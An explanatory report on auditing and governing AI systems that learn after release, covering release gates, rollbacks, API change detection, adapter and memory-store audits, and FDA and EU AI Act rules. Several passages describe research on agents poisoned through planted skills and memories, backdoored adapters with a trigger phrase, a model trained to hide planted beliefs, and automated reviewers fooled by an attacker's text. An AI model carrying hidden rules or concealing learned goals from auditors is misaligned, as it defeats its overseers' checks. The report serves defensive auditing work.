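Users can mark a warning as right or wrong. When the program retrains, each "wrong" mark multiplies the weight of the sentence behind the warning by 0.7, and each "right" mark multiplies it by 1.1. Four "right" marks make up for one "wrong" mark, and nine "wrong" marks reduce a sentence from its starting weight of 1 to the minimum of 0.05. Users who mark correct warnings as wrong because they find them annoying could therefore train the monitor to stop giving them.

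The gate compares the old and new versions on 100 test requests, half of them good and half bad. Its score, AUC, is the share of good–bad pairs that the monitor ranks correctly. The gate accepts the update if the score rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if the score falls by more than 0.01, and otherwise marks it as marginal. Those limits are too fine for such a small test, because each request belongs to 50 of the 2,500 pairs and can change the score by up to 0.02.

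The test set is also no longer independent, because Wang added bad examples based on the monitor's mistakes on these same requests. This raised the score from 0.84 to 0.92. On requests from real coding sessions, which another AI model had labelled, the monitor scored 0.83. Wang has tried the feedback loop only on artificial warnings.

The program's log of updates would be useful in other systems. Each entry depends on a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changes to an old entry are detectable. The same method could protect the shop's transition records, though it can't show whether an entry was accurate when written.

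### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback can't take back replies or refunds, so the shop has to find the affected conversations and correct them one by one. This is easier if every logged action includes the version of the system that took it.

Other components may have learned from the bad version's records, which stay in the log. If the shop restores last week's filter but keeps this week's memory store, customers get a combination nobody has tested. Restoring the whole snapshot avoids this but removes good updates made since. Deleting all the bad version's records may be wasteful, since complaints about its replies show what the next version should avoid.

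Deleting the original source of a problem may not fix it. Chen and colleagues cite SkillJack, an experiment in which attackers planted bad examples that an agent turned into reusable skills. In one system, 80% of the attacks that worked through those skills still worked after the original records were deleted. In EVOMAL, another experiment they cite, eight planted malicious skills led coding agents to write 31 to 64 new malicious ones, depending on the model.

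A rollback can remove only the copies and by-products that the operator finds. Chen and colleagues recommend isolating the suspect item and tracing what came from it before deleting it, because immediate deletion could destroy the evidence. The operator should check summaries, search indexes, skills, permissions and saved plans. The operator then lets learning resume for a fixed number of updates and repeats the same safety tests. If the problem returns, the transition records can help show whether the system learned it again or the cleanup missed something.

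### Who approves updates, and how quickly

*Test Before You Deploy* argues that the company using a hosted model should decide when to adopt an update, because the provider doesn't know what that company needs. The shop both develops and uses its own components, so someone other than the person who trained an update should approve it. The software also has to block unapproved updates, because a reviewer's refusal has no effect if the system loads the newest filter automatically.

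An automated reviewer can save time but depends on accurate information. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, automatic reviewers recognised that an action was very risky but approved it because the system presented an attacker's text as the user's request. A reviewer needs to see the source of an instruction as well as its content.

People have time to review only a limited number of updates. If the shop replays 1,000 requests and 2% get a different outcome, a staff member needs 40 minutes to review the 20 differences at two minutes each. That is manageable once a week. At Composer's fastest pace of a release every five hours, or about 34 a week, the same review would take about 23 hours a week.

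Slow feedback is a bigger obstacle for a small shop. Suppose an update raises the complaint rate from 5% to 7%. Detecting this with 80% power takes about 2,200 conversations with each version. If the shop splits its 1,000 weekly conversations equally between the two, the test takes more than four weeks. The shop would normally retrain the filter four times in that period. Limiting the new version to 10% of customers would expose fewer people to a fault, but the test would take longer.

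The shop could update less often, or it could limit what weekly updates may change. For example, a weekly update could adjust the filter's threshold within a narrow range after automatic tests, while a new tool or permission to issue refunds would need a person's approval and a longer trial. Once a month, the shop could run the current system and the fixed original on a larger test set, and stop the weekly updates if the current system scored too far below the original.

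## Inspecting what a component has learned

A release gate finds only the failures that someone thought to test for. An auditor can also examine the component itself, which is easier because it is separate from the base model. Everything the system has learned since release is in the component, so the auditor doesn't have to search billions of unchanged weights for it. The original system is also still available, so the auditor can run the same requests with and without the component and compare the results.

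How much this helps depends on the component and on the auditor's access to it. A person could read the 11 weights in Copilot's early filter in a minute, but an adapter may have millions, and no single weight is interpretable on its own. An outsider, such as a customer who rents the whole system, can't even switch the adapter off.

### Detecting a change from outside

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest few. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these log-probabilities to detect whether a rented model has changed. The program sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and stores the log-probabilities.

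The numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same, because the provider processes each request alongside other customers' requests and on different machines. The program therefore uses a permutation test:

1. It collects N replies from an earlier period and N from a later one.
2. For each token i, it averages the log-probability in each period, which gives āᵢ and b̄ᵢ.
3. It averages the absolute differences over all m tokens: S = (1/m) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.
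4. It mixes the 2N replies, splits them at random into two groups of N, and calculates S again. It repeats this many times.
5. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose the provider returns two tokens. The average for one moves from −0.50 to −0.56 and for the other from −1.20 to −1.10, so S is 0.08. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.08 or more, the p-value is 0.003, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

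To find out how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open models. Some versions were trained for 1 to 512 extra steps, with one conversation per step, updating either all the weights or a LoRA adapter. Others had some weights deleted or random noise added. The table compares the test with two alternatives by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

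| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probabilities could reveal a single step of full training, but all three methods had trouble with adapters. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far each kind of training had moved the weights of a small Qwen model:

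| Training steps | LoRA adapter | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ |

After 256 steps, the adapter had moved the model only 1/250 as far as full training had, and about as far as full training did in one step. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a low-rank update is smaller because it can at best reproduce the few largest parts of a full update. But they used the same very small step size for both, and engineers usually choose a larger one for adapters, so a real adapter may be easier to detect than these figures suggest. Distance is also a poor measure of harm, since a small change can still reverse an important answer.

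The team then checked 189 live models from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Nobody confirmed any of them, as two providers declined to give details and two didn't reply. The test can't show what changed, and either new weights or new server software can trigger it. It also needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them.

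*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's reply. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. With the randomness setting at its minimum, the model gives one token on some tries and the other on the rest. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which only one token appears.

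The program finds these prompts by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then records 50 replies to each of five such prompts, and each later check collects three more replies per prompt. It uses five prompts because, even when a prompt has two equally likely answers, three replies will all match a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five, if they are independent, is about 0.1%.

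On an extended version of TinyChange, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year. In 23 days of monitoring 53 live models, it found eight lasting changes. A provider's public change log confirmed one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model had started going to a different model with 14 billion weights.

Both methods suit changes to weights, because these slightly alter almost every output. A memory store affects only the requests for which it retrieves something, so sending "x" would probably not reveal that a lesson about refunds had been added. Such a check would be more useful to the shop as a cheap way to detect unannounced changes to its rented base model, with fuller tests whenever it signals a possible change.

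### Comparing a model with and without its adapter

An auditor who can run the model both ways can try to find out what the adapter has learned, even without seeing its training data. One approach compares activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through models before and after extra training. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference

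δ = average of (activations after training − activations before)

Researchers identified the tokens that δ, the change training made to a model's activations, most resembled. They also added a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it wrote, which exaggerates whatever the training taught. When they did this to a model trained on risky financial advice, it answered an unrelated request with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

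Minder and colleagues gave these activation results to an AI agent, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five questions to each model, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent also got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

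These were easy cases because each model had trained on a single narrow subject. A model can reduce its error on such data by always favouring the subject, even in text about something else. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad training for chat also left little or no trace.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare outputs instead of activations, which works better on mixed data. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. For a token v after the text x, the method calculates

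Δ(v, x) = logit with the training − logit without it

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Take 1,000 random web texts and the first 30 token positions of each.
2. At each of these 30,000 positions, calculate Δ for the whole vocabulary.
3. Record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at that position.
4. Count how often each token was recorded, and list the 100 most frequent.

A token near the top of the list has become more likely across many unrelated texts. This comparison can reveal more than reading the model's replies because it can detect changes far too small to affect what the model writes. Kocher and colleagues tested it on models trained on false facts about baking cakes, with up to twice as much ordinary text mixed in. It found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixing ratio, and an agent that used the list also did better. The test covered only one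 subject and one small base model.

They also tried a Llama model with 70 billion weights that another team had trained to hold 52 odd beliefs and then to hide them. One belief was that the programs that grade AI answers prefer recipes with chocolate. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". The tokens listed depended on the text used. Multilingual text produced names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems produced "odds" and "probability".

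Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without that knowledge who saw "Kotlin" would know to check what the model had learned about Kotlin, but not that it had learned to avoid one particular feature of the language. A second version of the method groups tokens that tend to rise together, and it separated cake words from programming words in a model trained on both topics.

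The shop could run this comparison after each update by switching the adapter on and off. For an adapter trained on delivery complaints, it would be no surprise if words like "parcel" and "courier" rose. If "guarantee" and "tomorrow" also rose, someone should check whether the adapter had learned to promise delivery dates. The shop should run the comparison on its customers' messages as well as on random text. An adapter trained on one kind of request, as in UNO, may be easier to read than one trained on the whole log, but nobody seems to have tested this on adapters trained from real feedback.

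### Reading the weights instead

Reading the adapter file would not require choosing any test text. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, compared the two approaches on updates with a known fault. The base model was a small version of Gemma that writes code. Bulut trained 48 clean adapters and 48 with a planted rule that made the code contact the wrong web address when the request contained a certain phrase.

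An AI reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, judged each adapter from a single page of text. It also received six example tasks, none of which contained the phrase, and a brief that described what the update was meant to do. Bulut prepared two kinds of page:

- For the weight page, a program calculated which tokens the change in the weights affected most, without running any text through the model.
- For the output page, the model read the six tasks and their correct answers, once with the update and once without it. The page listed tokens that the update had made at least twice as likely in three or more of the tasks.

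| Reviewer's evidence | Adapters with the planted rule flagged | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weight page | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Output page | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The output page worked even without the phrase because the rule had also made the wrong address slightly more likely in responses to ordinary requests, although the model almost never wrote it there.

The weight page failed partly because of its design. One of its two tables was empty because it describes a part of the model that these adapters didn't change. The other table listed a form of the wrong address for seven of the 48 adapters, but the reviewer flagged none of them. Bulut notes that the result applies only to this page and two adapter designs, and doesn't show that adapters are unreadable in general. When training changed all the weights, the reviewer found the rule in 40 of 47 models using the weight page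 and in 46 using the output page, a difference that could be due to chance.

The brief mattered as much as the evidence. When told in the brief that the new address was intended, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47 fully retrained models from the weight page, because the change was no longer a fault. A component that retrains itself every Sunday has no such brief unless someone writes one. The shop could write "This update should make refund letters less formal and change nothing else" and have a reviewer judge every difference against it.

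If faults are rare, even a good reviewer will produce mostly false alarms. If the shop reviews 100 updated adapters and one has learned a bad rule, a reviewer with Bulut's rates would have an 85% chance of flagging the bad one and would also flag about two good ones. These are few enough to check by hand, but a flag alone shouldn't trigger a rollback.

The example tasks were also similar to those the planted rule affected. Comparing outputs on questions about shoes could easily miss a bad rule about electric bicycles. A determined adversary may also be able to defeat some audits of this kind.

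### What an adapter's spectrum predicts

A program can also look for statistical patterns in an adapter's weights without translating them into words. An adapter changes a matrix along a few independent directions, limited in number by its rank, and its spectrum lists the strength of the change along each one. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) calculated the spectra of 38 adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights and measured how closely their directions matched those of an average healthy adapter.

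Ten healthy adapters had learned from good answers. Eight had learned to prefer harmful answers to harmless ones, and six to prefer unhelpful answers to helpful ones. A simple classifier separated these groups perfectly on a test set of only 11 adapters. The directions of the change were much more informative than its size, which mainly reflected how long training had lasted.

Paul then gave the models 330 harmful requests. Models with healthy adapters complied with 11.2% of them on average, while models with adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6%. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's "drift score" had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the compliance rate (1 would mean identical rankings).

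The score predicts harm less well than the correlation suggests. Nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between two groups. Adapters trained to be unhelpful also scored close to 1 but complied with only 15.3% of the harmful requests. The healthy adapters had learned by imitating answers and the others by comparing pairs of answers, so the score may partly measure the training method.

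Ten more adapters provide direct evidence that the method matters. Paul made them by inserting a pattern directly into the weights instead of training them. The classifier rated all ten healthier than every adapter trained on reversed preferences. They were a poor test because the model wrote gibberish with them attached, but the classifier did not detect a problem.

Paul's classifier had an advantage over Bulut's reviewer because it learned from labelled examples of bad adapters made in the same way as those it had to judge. The shop has no such examples. It could make some by training a few test adapters on reversed ratings, but its real problems may look different. Paul also made all the bad adapters on purpose, so it is unknown whether a spectrum would reveal gradual drift caused by ordinary customer feedback.

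### Auditing a store of written lessons

A memory store needs no translation, and an auditor can read each lesson together with its history if the system has kept it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a format in which every entry links back to the user's request, the agent's planning step, the tool call that produced the content and the permission to save it, and carries an expiry date. For the shop's lesson about refunds for damaged goods, the most useful fields would be:

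| Field | The shop's entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source episode | The conversation about the cracked mug | Whether the conversation supports the lesson |
| Feedback | A supervisor reversed the refusal | Whether that person could set policy or made a single exception |
| Author | The base model, version 3 | Which other lessons the same version wrote |
| Use count | Retrieved 140 times | Which lessons to read first |
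| Expiry date | The next change to the returns policy | Whether the lesson is out of date |

Chen and colleagues also propose recording how much authority an entry has and what it may influence later. This information tends to disappear when a model merges lessons. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes how a summary can combine many episodes with known sources but keep no record of those sources. An auditor then can't tell whether a rule rests on 20 conversations or one, or which version to restore.

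A link to a source doesn't guarantee that the source supports the lesson. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) audited 400 memories that AI systems had written from long conversations. They checked each memory against the passages it cited, then against up to 12 more passages from earlier in the history. Almost 60% of the memories unsupported by their citations were supported by other passages, so an auditor who checked only citations would delete many good lessons. Between 17% and 21% of all memories, depending on the dataset, still lacked support after both checks.

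Some unsupported memories combined true facts into a claim nobody had made. The memory "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, the job and the connection between them. In the shop, a customer might mention a late parcel and later cancel an order. The model might then write that the customer cancelled because of the delay.

AI checkers missed most of these errors, accepting 59% to 89% of the unsupported memories depending on the model and method. In its most thorough check, one Qwen model accepted 91% of the 313 good memories and 77% of the 78 bad ones, which reduced the share of bad memories only from 20% to about 17%. Asking for more detailed checks can make a checker reject more good memories. The exact figures are uncertain because models supplied most of the reference labels.

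### When harmless lessons combine

Even if every lesson is true and well supported, the store as a whole can still cause harm. Suppose the shop's store contains these three:

- "Don't ask for information that the customer has already given."
- "Customers who quote an order number usually placed the order."
- "Change the delivery address at once if the parcel hasn't left the warehouse."

A reviewer could reasonably approve each of the three on its own. But if the system retrieves them all for the same request, the assistant may redirect a parcel for anyone with an order number, without checking who they are.

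Zhao and colleagues found that harmless memories together made agents less safe in a simulated household, as they had on web tasks. Agents that retrieved seven or nine memories at a time behaved unsafely more often than agents that retrieved one or three, and the gap persisted as the agents gained experience. Lin and colleagues point out that this drift is hard to notice because each update can look reasonable and the loss of safety appears only over a long series of updates. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that agents can turn scattered biases in their memory into a settled, unsafe way of reasoning, and that they behaved much more safely on the same tasks without memory. Some of its memories were misleading, so it is weaker evidence about memory stores in which every lesson is sound.

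The shop cannot read every combination of lessons, since even 200 lessons form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. But the system retrieves only some of these combinations, and the shop can log which lessons the system used for each reply. It can then rerun risky requests, such as address changes and large refunds, once with the retrieved lessons and once with none.

If the reply is unsafe only with the lessons, the shop can leave them out one at a time. For a request that retrieved five lessons, this takes seven runs in all, or more if the model's replies vary enough that each version needs repeating. In the address example, leaving out any one of the three lessons might restore the identity check, so the test wouldn't identify a single bad lesson. The shop would have to add the missing condition to the rule about addresses and rerun the same requests.

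## Legal rules for systems that change after release

Regulators normally approve a product on the assumption that it will stay the same. If a manufacturer retrains part of its product every few weeks, the version the regulator examined soon disappears from the market. American and European rules deal with this similarly. The developer describes its planned changes in advance, and changes that follow the plan don't need new approval.

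The American rules cover only medical devices. The strictest part of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, education and credit decisions, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. The shop's support assistant is not among them, but the shop must tell customers they are talking to an AI. If the shop used a similar system to rank job applicants, the high-risk rules would apply.

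### The American change control plan

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. By law, it can skip this step for changes in a plan the FDA has already authorised. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (reissued August 2025) recommends what to put in such a plan for a device that uses AI. Plans are optional, and the law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable.

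FDA staff went through the three parts of a plan in the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). They were describing the version from December 2024, but the August version has the same three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. It states whether people or software will install the change, and whether every device gets the same update or each site gets its own.
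2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data, retraining, evaluation and release, and sets the results that an update must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

The FDA recommends that the plan include a small number of changes, each specific enough to test. Retraining to improve accuracy is a typical example, provided the new data come from the same patient population and the same type and range of input. The plan can include automatic updates, but these are more complicated to review, and the FDA suggests setting clear limits on how much they may change the system.

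Before releasing an update, the manufacturer checks whether the plan lists the change and whether the update followed the plan's methods and met its performance requirements. If so, the manufacturer documents and releases the update. If not, the ordinary rules apply and will usually require a new submission, since a plan is meant to contain only changes that would have needed one anyway. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August version also has a flowchart for this decision.

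In an FDA example, an imaging system uses a drug to help highlight possible cancers. Retraining makes the system 20% faster without making it less accurate. The plan allows this change, so the manufacturer can release the update. Using the system with a different dose of the drug is not in the plan and needs a new submission.

### A diagnostic tool retrained every quarter

Imagine a tool that looks for pneumonia in adults' chest X-rays. A frozen image model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, and a small classifier uses the list to decide whether to warn the doctor. Only the classifier changes after release. The plan could contain the following:

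| Part | The manufacturer's entry |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Staff retrain the classifier every quarter on new X-rays of adults from the same types of machine. All hospitals get the same version. |
| Modification protocol | Two radiologists confirm each diagnosis. Test patients never appear in the training data. The new version must detect at least 92% of pneumonia cases and clear at least 90% of patients without pneumonia. |
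| Impact assessment | A missed case could delay treatment, and false warnings could lead to needless antibiotics. Staff compare every version with the one the FDA authorised, including for older patients and for each type of machine. |

The plan would then apply to later changes like this:

| Proposed update | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The new classifier detects 94% of cases and clears 91% of healthy patients | The manufacturer can release it |
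| It detects 96% but clears only 87% | The manufacturer can't release it under the plan |
| Staff train it on which warnings doctors dismissed, instead of on confirmed diagnoses | The plan doesn't cover it, even if the results are better |
| The manufacturer replaces the frozen image model | The plan doesn't cover it, and the change probably needs a new submission |
| Hospitals want to use the tool on children | The change needs a new submission, because the FDA authorised the tool for adults |

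These answers are inferences from the FDA's general test, which has no special rule for frozen base models. Freezing the image model makes the plan easier to write because there is less to describe and test. The manufacturer must still test the whole tool, since the classifier determines which patients get a warning.

As with any release gate, the test also has to be large enough. With 200 pneumonia patients, a classifier whose true detection rate had fallen to 90% would still reach 92% on the test about one time in five. With 2,000 patients, that would happen less than one time in a hundred.

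### Planned changes under the AI Act

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, its provider (usually the developer) needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" makes a new assessment necessary. According to the definition in Article 3, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, a change after release is a substantial modification if

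- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and
- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

Article 43 also says that when a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A component that staff retrain by hand every quarter might not fit that description. This probably makes little difference, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes.

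*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to assess employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, this is likely to be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether routine retraining on the past year's applications counts as one, because it may change how well the system works for different demographic groups. Lowering the shortlist cut-off is also an unclear case, even though it changes neither the code nor the training data. The paper is part of a series whose supporters include Apple and Microsoft.

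In another variant, the vendor replaces the system's underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. A company that rents its base model could face this problem without changing anything itself.

Whether an update needs a new assessment therefore depends largely on what the first one covered, and Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that scope. A broad plan reduces the need for later assessments but gives less assurance about any particular update. The Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes, so a statement such as "we may retrain the model to improve it" should not be enough.

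An update can also follow its plan and still cause problems in another system. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how sensitive its alarms are afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it on data from more recent patients, as planned, and its estimates improve. But the alarm system was tested with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

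### Feedback loops and monitoring after release

If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The retailer's ranking system could create this kind of feedback loop. If it ranked a group too low, members of that group would rarely reach the shortlist, so the group would provide few successful examples for retraining.

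To detect such a bias, the retailer may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health, which data-protection law treats as especially sensitive. A 2026 amendment allows companies that provide or use high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

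Under Article 72, the provider must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, following a written plan, and check that it still meets the requirements. Where relevant, this includes analysing how the system interacts with other AI systems, which would matter in the hospital. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for these plans.

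Deployment logs could supply much of this data, but they contain no outcomes for rejected applications, so the retailer's plan should also have people review a random sample of those.

### New dates and an exemption for older systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The law firm Cooley lists the old and new dates:

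| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, exempts systems already on the market by the relevant date unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". The exemption covers almost the whole Act, including the rules on feedback loops and monitoring, but not the bans on certain practices. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

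The exemption applies to a type and model of system, not just to the copies already sold. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of its hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

### Would many small updates end the exemption?

Suppose that hiring system has a frozen base model and a component that the vendor retrains every week. By the end of 2029, the vendor would have released about a hundred updates since the rules took effect. The Act doesn't state whether small changes add up to a significant one.

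The vendor could argue that retraining changes the weights but not the design, since the architecture, procedure and purpose stay the same. An applicant could reply that a hundred updates may change who gets shortlisted more than one redesign would. The 2026 regulation's explanation doesn't settle this, because it first describes the exemption as lasting while the design "remains unchanged" and then refers to "any significant change".

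The original Act's recitals treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This helps classify a change of purpose, such as using the system to decide promotions, which would probably end the exemption. It helps less with retraining, because whether an update is a substantial modification depends on what the provider planned in its first conformity assessment. An exempt system may never have had that assessment, and so may have no approved plan to compare updates with.

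Routine retraining on the same kind of data probably would not end the exemption by itself, but replacing the base model or adding a major new function might. This is an inference, and a court or regulator could decide differently. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, and in June 2026 Schnurr described them as still in development. Until the question is settled, the vendor would be wise to keep the version it was selling on 2 December 2027 and compare later versions with it, which a careful release gate would involve anyway.

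The exemption also gives the vendor a reason to keep an old base model. If switching to a safer one counts as a significant change, the vendor would have to bring the whole system into compliance, whereas retraining the old system's component might create no new legal obligations.

### The dispute over the delay

Before the regulation passed, critics objected to its combination of later dates and a lasting exemption. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who called the exemption "a loophole". Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that a hiring system released before December 2027 could stay outside it indefinitely. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory expected that some companies might rush risky systems onto the market to avoid the cost of complying.

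The European Union said it delayed the requirements because the technical standards for meeting them were late and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were not in place on time. Keeping the original date would have raised costs and forced companies to prepare for assessments without knowing exactly how to pass them.

This is a good argument for postponing the rules but a weaker one for exempting systems indefinitely, because providers of older systems could also use the standards once they exist. The exemption was already in the original Act, but the delay gave companies another 16 months to release exempt systems for the listed uses. Vranken's warning was a prediction, and it is unknown whether many companies are rushing to do so.

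### Removing personal data from a component

The EU's data-protection law still applies alongside the AI Act, and it covers the shop's assistant as well as high-risk systems. In many circumstances, it gives people the right to have their personal data erased. Customers' messages contain names, addresses and sometimes details about their health. The shop can delete a conversation from its log, but an adapter trained on that conversation may have memorised parts of it. The law has no specific rule for trained weights, so how far the right to erasure covers them depends on whether they still contain personal data.

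Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, designed a system that makes such data easier to remove:

1. The operator divides its data into groups, for example by who may see them, and trains a separate LoRA adapter on each group. The base model stays frozen.
2. When a request arrives, a small program finds the adapter whose training data are most similar to it, leaving out any that the user has no right to use.
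3. To delete a document, the operator discards the adapter that learned from it and trains a replacement on the rest of the group.

The replacement adapter was trained without the deleted document, so it can't have memorised it. Trying to remove the document's influence from an adapter already trained on it would not guarantee this.

To test this, Fleshman and Van Durme showed each model the first half of a web page and measured how well it predicted the second half. Perplexity (lower is better) rose sharply after they deleted the pages and retrained the adapters:

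| Base model | Before deletion | After deletion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.7 | 25.8 | 15-fold |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 15.4 | 11-fold |
| Llama 2 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 7-fold |
| Falcon | 2.9 | 13.4 | 5-fold |

Retraining one adapter took as little as 1/80 of the computation needed to retrain on all the data. Training a separate adapter on each month of news also prevented forgetting, for the same reason as in UNO.

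The main weakness was that the program picked the right adapter only 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Combining the two or three best matches made the predictions worse, and with Gemma raised perplexity from 3.1 to at least 588. The tests used models of about seven billion weights and text from web pages and news articles, not customer conversations. They also didn't include attempts to extract deleted text from the system.

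The guarantee covers only the retrained adapter. If the base model was trained on the same page, it may still retain the page's contents. The shop would also have to look for the customer's data in its memory store, its test cases and any adapter it had trained to imitate the old one.

How much retraining the shop avoids depends on how deletion requests are spread across the groups. Suppose it has 12 adapters of equal size and handles deletions once a month. If 20 customers ask for deletion and each appears in one randomly chosen group, about ten of the 12 adapters will need retraining, so the shop avoids only about a sixth of the work. It avoids even less if customers appear in several groups. Grouping conversations by customer would help, but the shop may get better replies by grouping them by topic, as UNO does.

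To retrain an adapter without one customer's messages, the shop also has to keep everyone else's, and data-protection law limits how long it may do so. If the shop has already deleted the other conversations the adapter was trained on, it can't train a replacement, and the only sure way to remove the customer's data is to stop using the adapter.
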